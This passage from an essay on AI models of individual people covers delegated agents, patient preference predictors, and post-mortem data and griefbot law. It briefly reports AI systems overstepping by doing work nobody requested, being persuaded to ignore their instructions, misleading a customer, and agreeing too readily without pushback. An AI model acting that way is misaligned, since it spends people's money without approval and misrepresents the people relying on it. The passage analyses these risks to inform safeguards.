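Nuala might want her model to answer routine email or order books for the library. The tools for this already exist. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected mainly that the people messaging with the user get no notice and can't opt out.

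A model can overstep without anyone intending it to. Kim and colleagues used simulated programmers to instruct coding assistants in place of the real users they copied. In 52% of the replays, the simulated user asked at least once for work that the real user never requested. An unnecessary code review does little harm, but if a model of Nuala booked an extra service for the van, it would spend the council's money.

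The council would probably have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. By similar reasoning, a garage that accepted the booking in good faith could hold the council to the booking. The council would have a much better defence if a stranger had broken in and made it.

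Wellyanto and colleagues suggest matching the model's freedom to the stakes. It could act alone on trivial matters but would need the person's approval before it spent money or made a legal commitment. They argue that this limit can't depend on the prompt, because people can often persuade a language model to ignore its instructions. Separate software has to block a payment until the person approves it.

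### Sounding right and being wrong

Spending limits don't protect a person whose model misrepresents her opinions. In *InterviewSim*, the prompts that best matched people's personalities contained their 100 most relevant past answers. These prompts produced a closer match than prompts containing 1,000 past answers in order (75.6% against 70.2%, with Claude as the judge), but they also led to more contradictions of known facts (14.9% of answers against 12.4%). Two other AI judges gave different figures but showed the same pattern.

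One participant in Wellyanto and colleagues' study called the other player incompetent and got no response, although the real man "would've pushed back". This failure to push back could matter a lot in a model of Nuala, a former shop steward. If the council asked the model whether drivers would accept a shorter lunch break, it might simply agree, whereas Nuala would ask what the drivers would get in return.

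A model may also imitate people better in some languages than in others. Münker and colleagues measured how much wording their fine-tuned model's replies shared with real replies on X, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.24 in English and 0.02 in German, but they had also collected nearly a hundred times as many English replies.

Annoni and colleagues worry that the label "digital twin" makes people trust such answers too much, especially in medicine. They think one mark of a good imitation is that the person it imitates would recognise and endorse its answers. Nuala could apply this test by reading fifty of her model's answers before anyone relied on them, but an unconscious patient can't do this.

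### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can't decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Relatives get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the history of a statistical alternative, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Their method would survey many people about imagined illnesses, then predict a patient's wishes from details such as age, sex and religion.

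Critics replied that a patient deserves a decision that reflects her own values, not those of people like her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on each patient's own data. The paper describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

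The predictor could learn from a patient's emails, social media posts, health records and purchases. A patient who plans ahead could also answer questions about treatment, or play games that make her trade one outcome against another. Relatives could fill gaps by answering questions about her. The predictor would then estimate which treatment she would want, how much say she would give her family, and how certain she would be.

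Most people never write an advance directive, a document that states their wishes in case they lose the capacity to decide. For patients with no relatives, the predictor might be the only source of personal guidance. It might also relieve relatives who feel a life depends on their guess. In one survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

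S never consented to any of this, which is a serious difficulty. Earp and colleagues would prefer permission in advance. They list four options for cases without it: ask a relative to consent, use only public material, go ahead anyway, or don't use the predictor. They don't choose among them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they add that a hospital could run the model on its own computers. This would keep S's emails from outside companies, but she might have minded more if her husband learned what she had told a friend.

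Critics also doubt that social media posts show what people really value, since many users present a flattering version of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that people do the same when they discuss future care with a doctor. They would let each person exclude any source of data.

The evidence on accuracy is limited. Earp and colleagues haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, but they report that other researchers, including two of their critics, have built something similar by different methods. That system was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives typically are. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each choice was. If 68% of people would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would do nearly as well.

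Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If S once wrote that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message with its date and context, which are lost in fine-tuning. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model's prediction reflects what people in general tend to want, though it appears to be based on her own words. Marchegiani proposes that AI instead search the patient's files and show the family the relevant passages word for word, both for and against a treatment.

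Both sides cite an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, and both misread it. Earp and colleagues put the model's accuracy at about 85%, and Marchegiani puts it at 84%. But the study divided the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the share of answers the model got right was lower than either figure.

Marchegiani's search tool seems better for most families, because they can judge a real message themselves. But the dilemma leaves out a large middle ground, since a patient's messages may imply much more than they state, as Park and colleagues' interviews did. A careful hospital could show the family the passages first and then the model's estimate.

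Average accuracy is also the wrong standard for S, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let *p* be the probability that she would want the feeding to stop. Suppose that stopping when she wanted to live is *c* times as bad as continuing when she wanted to die. Stopping has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*) and continuing has an expected cost of *p*, so stopping is better only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

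The doctors need to be more than 50% sure before stopping if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than 90% sure if stopping wrongly is nine times as bad. A predictor that is right for 70% of patients is therefore useful to S only if it can identify the cases in which it is much more reliable. Earp and colleagues want it to report a confidence level, partly because language models can give confident-sounding answers that are wrong.

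Researchers can check those confidence levels only on people who can still answer. They could ask healthy people about imagined illnesses, or compare predictions with what patients said shortly before they lost capacity. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm the answer for S herself.

The predictor may be most useful before doctors need it to work out what a patient would want. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that it could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. Irish law already lets Nuala refuse treatments in advance and name someone to represent her. If she corrected the draft and signed it, her doctors would have her own decision and would need the predictor only for situations the document didn't cover.

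### Disclosure, logs and revocation

The EU's AI Act generally requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. People who talk to Nuala's model also need to know who runs it, whether she agreed to it, and whether a given answer is something she said or a guess. A fraudster will leave all this out, so her brother also needs a way to check, such as ringing her usual number. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a technical way for platforms to verify that a model has the person's authority.

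A log should record who used the model, for what purpose, and what it said or did in Nuala's name. Without one, she would struggle to prove that the model had exceeded her instructions. But a full log would also contain other people's secrets. If someone who borrows the model tells it about his bankruptcy, Nuala has no obvious right to read that. In most cases it would be enough to record the model's actions and its statements on her behalf, and to delete those records after a fixed period.

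She should be able to stop the model at any time, and her own word should override anything it has said. Stopping it doesn't cancel orders it has already placed, and a supplier who doesn't know it has been stopped may accept another. Permissions that expire each month unless she renews them would limit the damage. For copies she never authorised, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure like copyright takedown, in which she would report an "identity infringement" and the host would remove the copy. That could work for a copy on a public website, but not for one on her former husband's laptop.

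An expiring permission suits a model that orders books, but a medical predictor's permission would lapse just when doctors needed it. Nuala would have to decide in advance who could consult the predictor, who could overrule it and who could turn it off. She might be awake but confused, and resist a treatment the model predicts she would accept. Earp and colleagues think a patient's present attitudes may deserve weight of their own, so her doctors shouldn't treat the prediction as permission to ignore her.

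## What happens to the model after death?

A model of Nuala can keep answering questions long after she dies, but she can no longer withdraw from the study, correct the model or object to a new use. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though some countries give relatives a say or honour instructions left in advance. Laws on likeness mostly protect a face or a voice, so they usually don't cover a text model of someone's values.

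### What death takes away

The GDPR lets each member state decide whether to protect data about the dead. According to *Our Data After Us* (2025), a report by the French data protection regulator CNIL, eleven states have made rules of some kind, while Germany and the Netherlands are among those that have not. Ireland requires only that organisations keep such data secure. If Nuala died, her university would still have to guard her transcript against hackers, but data protection law would give her family no right to see it or have it erased.

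Her brother would keep his own rights, because the story of his arrest is still information about a living person. European regulators recognised this kind of indirect protection in 2007, using the example of haemophilia, where a dead parent's illness can reveal that a child has it too.

Nobody can check the model's new answers after Nuala dies. While she is alive, the university can ask her the same questions and count its mistakes. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so an interview from 2026 is a poor guide to what she would have thought in 2046. If the record covers her whole life, it also includes opinions she gave up. The model's answers may also change when the host switches to a newer language model, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

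Even if the dead can't be harmed, what happens to her model after she dies may matter to Nuala while she is alive. CNIL cites legal research suggesting that people may censor themselves if they fear that a model will reveal their secrets after they die. Nuala might not mention her depression to an interviewer if she thought her daughter could one day question a model about it. Protecting the dead therefore also helps researchers get honest answers. That is a good reason for protection lasting a few decades, but a weak one for permanent protection, which would get in the way of historians and of families who want to tell their own stories.

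### Laws on the data and likeness of the dead

| Law | Who decides | How long it lasts | Does it reach a text model of someone's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data law | The person in advance, otherwise the heirs | No fixed term | Probably, through the data |
| Danish data law | The holder, under the same duties as before | 10 years | Yes |
| Danish likeness bill | Presumably the heirs | 50 years in the 2025 draft | No |
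| Tennessee's likeness law | Heirs, or whoever acquired the right | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | Only if it trades on the person's name |
| California's likeness law | Whoever the person chose, otherwise close family | 70 years | Mostly no |
| Chinese data law | Close relatives, unless the person arranged otherwise | No fixed term | Probably, through the data |

France has the most developed system of advance instructions. Under Article 85 of its data protection act, anyone can leave directives on the storage, erasure and disclosure of their data after death. A specific directive goes to one company or institution, and a general one covers all of the person's data. *Post-mortem data* (Chatellier, 2025) explains that the law provided for a single register of general directives, but the government never issued the decrees needed to set it up. People can still leave their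 instructions with a notary.

If someone leaves no directive, the heirs can close accounts, object to further use of the data and receive files that resemble family mementoes. If Nuala were French, she could therefore order the university to erase her transcript, and her daughter could object to a company's model of her. But the act predates the sale of convincing simulations, and it's unclear whether it allows heirs to authorise one. It also works badly if the heir who could object is the person who wants the chatbot.

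Denmark applies the GDPR to people's data for ten years after their death. This protects someone in Nuala's position better than the proposed Danish right to one's likeness, which wouldn't cover her predicted opinions.

In Tennessee, as Onwurah notes, the right in a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness passes to their heirs. It lasts ten years after death and continues for as long as the heirs use it commercially, but it can lapse after two years without such use. That suits Elvis Presley's estate, which sells his image, but a family that wants to leave a dead mother in peace could lose the right by not using her likeness commercially. The consent rule in Onwurah's British bill would not cover the dead.

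California's law lasts longer but covers fewer people. It applies only to someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. Since 2025 it has also required consent to use a realistic digital replica in a film, recording or similar work, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. A dead actor's family could stop a studio from making a new film with his face. But Nuala's family would have trouble showing that her name had commercial value, and a typed answer isn't a replica under this law.

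Chinese law gives relatives more control over the data. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, close relatives may consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. Separate rules require consent for editing someone's face or voice with AI, and labels on AI-generated content. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed to stop companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) cites a news report that some customers of the Chinese company Super Brain had already used its replicas to hide a death from an older relative.

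Inheritance law can give families the material to build a model of someone who has died. In Germany, the parents of a 15-year-old girl who was killed by a train wanted to know whether she had been suicidal. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that they had inherited her Facebook account. Facebook gave them a 14,000-page document, and in 2020 the court ruled that it had to let them into the account itself, to read it as she could. The parents had a strong reason to look, but an archive like that would also be enough to build a detailed model of the girl, and it contains messages from friends who are still alive.

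American law is stricter about messages. Executors can generally get a list of a dead person's correspondence, but they need the person's prior consent or a court order to read it. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) points out that these rules deal mainly with email and social media, not AI personas, and that a company's terms of service may override the person's wishes.

### The dead, the giver and the user

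Debate about models of the dead has focused mainly on memorial chatbots. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, argue that earlier writers considered either the dead or the bereaved and neglected conflicts between them. They distinguish the data donor, whose data goes into the chatbot, from the data recipient, who holds that data after the donor dies, and the service interactant, who talks to the chatbot. If Nuala's daughter uploaded Nuala's texts so that a grandchild could chat with the model, all three would have interests in it, but only the daughter would have made a choice about it.

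Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska use invented cases to show how these interests can conflict. In one, Bianca uploads her grandmother's messages to a free service that makes a chatbot of her. While Bianca is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the chatbot suggests ordering it from a delivery app. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother, but the service lets her delete only her account, not the chatbot. In another case, a dying father secretly makes a chatbot of himself and prepays for twenty years. His son wants nothing to do with it and keeps getting emails from it. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company refuses to turn it off because its contract was with her father.

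We can't tell from these cases how often such things happen, but they show why the donor's consent isn't enough. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that both the donor and the intended user should agree to the chatbot. They also want services to allow only adult users, explain the risks, keep chatbots off public social media, and retire them respectfully when the family asks or nobody has used them for a long time.

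They would not ban chatbots made without the dead person's consent, partly because a company can't easily verify it. Instead, the service would ask the relative questions such as whether the dead person had ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. A grieving son can easily skip such a question. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Hollanek told a Polish news agency that nobody can get consent from the dead. Consent is hard to verify when a relative uploads old texts, but that's a poor excuse for a university or company that interviewed the person itself, since it could have asked.

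It seems reasonable to treat a refusal and a permission differently. If Nuala said she didn't want a model after her death, her family can respect this without giving up much, even if they miss her. But her permission shouldn't oblige anyone to talk to the model, and her children should be able to stop it from contacting them.

### Generative ghosts

Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder call an AI agent that represents a dead person a "generative ghost" if it can produce new content. Some generative ghosts may also act, for instance by earning money. Many older memorial chatbots did less. Fredbot, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil built from his father's papers, answered only in exact quotations. A personal value model becomes a generative ghost when the person dies and someone leaves it running, so Nuala's university could create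 one without deciding to.

Morris and Brubaker set out the choices a builder faces. The person can make the ghost before death, or others can make it afterwards. It can speak as the dead person or about them. It can stay as the person was or keep changing by taking in news and family events. They suspect that a ghost that speaks as the dead person is riskier when it represents a friend or relative than when it represents a distant historical figure, because a mourner may come to believe the ghost really is the person.

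A value model that describes Nuala in the third person would also be more accurate than one that speaks as her. A reader can check the statement "In 2026 Nuala told an interviewer that she supported the strike", whereas "I support the strike" may refer to a strike that began ten years after her death. A model restricted to quotations, like Fredbot, couldn't invent an opinion for her, although it could still mislead by choosing the wrong passage. It also couldn't answer most new questions, and answering them is the main reason to build a value model.

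The possible benefits are considerable. A ghost might comfort a widower, explain where the insurance papers are, preserve a dying language or help historians question the past in new ways. Morris and Brubaker also suggest that a dead author's ghost could go on writing and support the family. The income may be welcome, but it gives heirs a reason to keep the ghost running whatever the author would have wanted.

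Some of the risks come from accurate ghosts. A builder can tell a ghost not to mention an affair, but it may still correctly infer and reveal that the dead person was gay. It could also keep reminding a family of quarrels they would otherwise gradually forget. Other risks come from errors, or from criminals who take over the ghost and demand a ransom. Morris and Brubaker suggest that ghosts might speak only when addressed and may need an emergency off switch.

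Turning a ghost off can hurt too. Mourners may feel that they have lost the person again, which researchers call a second loss. Chatellier reports a Swiss study that found that half of 658 digital services connected with death no longer existed in 2024. The family therefore needs the same notice and copy of the record as a living owner, if the dead person had agreed to that.

### What the public and users think

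A polling firm surveyed 2,112 French adults for CNIL in November 2024. Only 8% were certain they would let relatives use their data to train an AI after their death, and another 20% thought it likely. Respondents were about as reluctant to supply the data themselves while alive. CNIL concludes that they object to the practice itself, not just to a lack of control over the data.

Even fewer, about 23%, thought they might use such an AI to "communicate" with a dead loved one. Parents were more open to these systems than people without children, and so were people who had already interacted with a dead person's online account. CNIL suggests that familiarity may make the idea more acceptable, but people who like keeping in touch with the dead online may also have been more open to it from the start.

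The survey was about family chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people would let a university keep a value model for research. Someone could easily object to a family chatbot but be willing to have their model used in a study of housing policy. But about seven in ten respondents were unwilling or undecided about a family chatbot, so it would be hard to justify assuming that a dead person had agreed to one.

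Much less evidence comes from people who have used these systems. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had turned to chatbots and mostly described them as helpful. In a South Korean documentary from 2020, a mother met a virtual-reality version of her seven-year-old daughter. She wrote afterwards that the meeting had been part of her mourning and that she didn't imagine a continuing relationship, although critics feared it would encourage denial. These accounts show that the experience can help some people, but not how many it harms, because people who had a bad experience may be less willing to talk about it. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group of mourners, some using chatbots and some not, for a year or more.

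### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI copy of his face and voice addressed Horcasitas and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote its words. According to CNIL, she was convinced that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, though she could not say that she forgave him herself. The judge told the family that he loved the AI and had heard the forgiveness in it.

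The AI supplied Pelkey's appearance and voice, not his values. His sister predicted what he would have said, and the court knew that the video was an imitation. She had known him all her life, and he was religious, so there was some evidence that he might have forgiven the man who shot him. Pelkey had left no known instructions about whether anyone could imitate him.

Wales could have told the judge in her own voice that she thought her brother would forgive. The judge would have received the same information, but he probably wouldn't have felt that he had heard it from the victim. That feeling is the problem, because it gave her opinion the force of her brother's testimony. A professor of ethics at Carnegie Mellon University didn't doubt the family's sincerity but worried that later uses might not match what victims wanted.

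Prosecutors had asked for nine and a half years, and the judge gave Horcasitas ten and a half. The forgiveness in the video evidently didn't produce a light sentence, but nobody knows what he would have received without it. Courts could reduce the risk by accepting a relative's prediction only as the relative's own statement, alongside anything the dead person actually wrote or recorded.

### The interview with a model of Joaquin Oliver

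Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. On 4 August 2025, which would have been his 25th birthday, the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI version of him that his parents had made. Acosta asked it for a solution to gun violence, and it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community involvement.

This was closer to a personal value model than the Pelkey video was, because software composed the answers. At about twelve, Joaquin had written a school letter in favour of background checks for gun buyers, so the model's general position was probably not invented. But the letter is weak evidence of his views on mental health policy, and it doesn't show whether he would have wanted a simulation of himself to campaign. He was also too young when he died to have made a legally binding choice about it.

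To test how much of the interview came from Joaquin, someone could put Acosta's questions to the same language model, giving it only Joaquin's age and how he died. If the answers were much the same, the record had contributed very little, and the audience was hearing what a language model would generate for a murdered teenager like him. Park and colleagues' generic simulation often matched real people's answers, so a plausible answer is weak evidence of a faithful model.

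Joaquin's parents have campaigned against gun violence since his death, and they have every right to say what they believe he would think. The objection is to presenting an answer he never gave as his own. A broadcaster could address much of this objection by showing his real letter first, labelling the rest as a prediction and naming the people who chose the material.

### A research promise after the participant has died

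Stanford has promised to honour removal requests for 25 years, but many participants will die before that period ends. About 1.1% of American adults die each year. At that rate, about 24% of the 1,052 participants, or roughly 250 people, would die within 25 years (1 − 0.989^25). The true number will probably be higher, because death rates rise with age.

Dead participants can't send a removal request, and the American rules on research no longer cover them, because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person. The university may still feel bound by what it told participants, and its restrictions on who can use the data still apply after they die. But unless the consent form names somebody who can act for a dead participant, it's unclear whether the university should honor a widow's removal request, or what it should do if a son disagrees with her.

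The best solution is to let each participant name that person at the start. Nuala could choose her brother, a friend or nobody. If she names nobody, the university could accept a removal request from her closest relatives, but it should be much stricter about giving them access. She told the interviewer about her depression on the understanding that only academic researchers would use the transcript, and her death doesn't entitle her family to it.

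If a participant leaves no instructions, the default should depend on how the model would be used. Continuing the kind of research Nuala agreed to seems acceptable, because she expected it and it harms her family very little. Turning the same transcript into a memorial chatbot, a public exhibit or a commercial product would need permission she gave while alive. The university should also stop using her record to predict her views on events after her death, unless it is studying how such predictions go wrong.

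The university also has to find out that she has died. France publishes a monthly file of deaths, so a French university could check its list of participants against it. Elsewhere, researchers might write to participants every year or two and ask them to confirm their choices. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja has proposed a more general right to refuse, "do not bot me", which people could put in their wills. Companies would need a register to consult, and no international system yet lets them confirm a death electronically. Without waiting for such a system, a university can add a page to its consent form where participants state whether to delete the record at death, who may decide afterwards, whether relatives may talk to the model, and on what date the university must turn it off.
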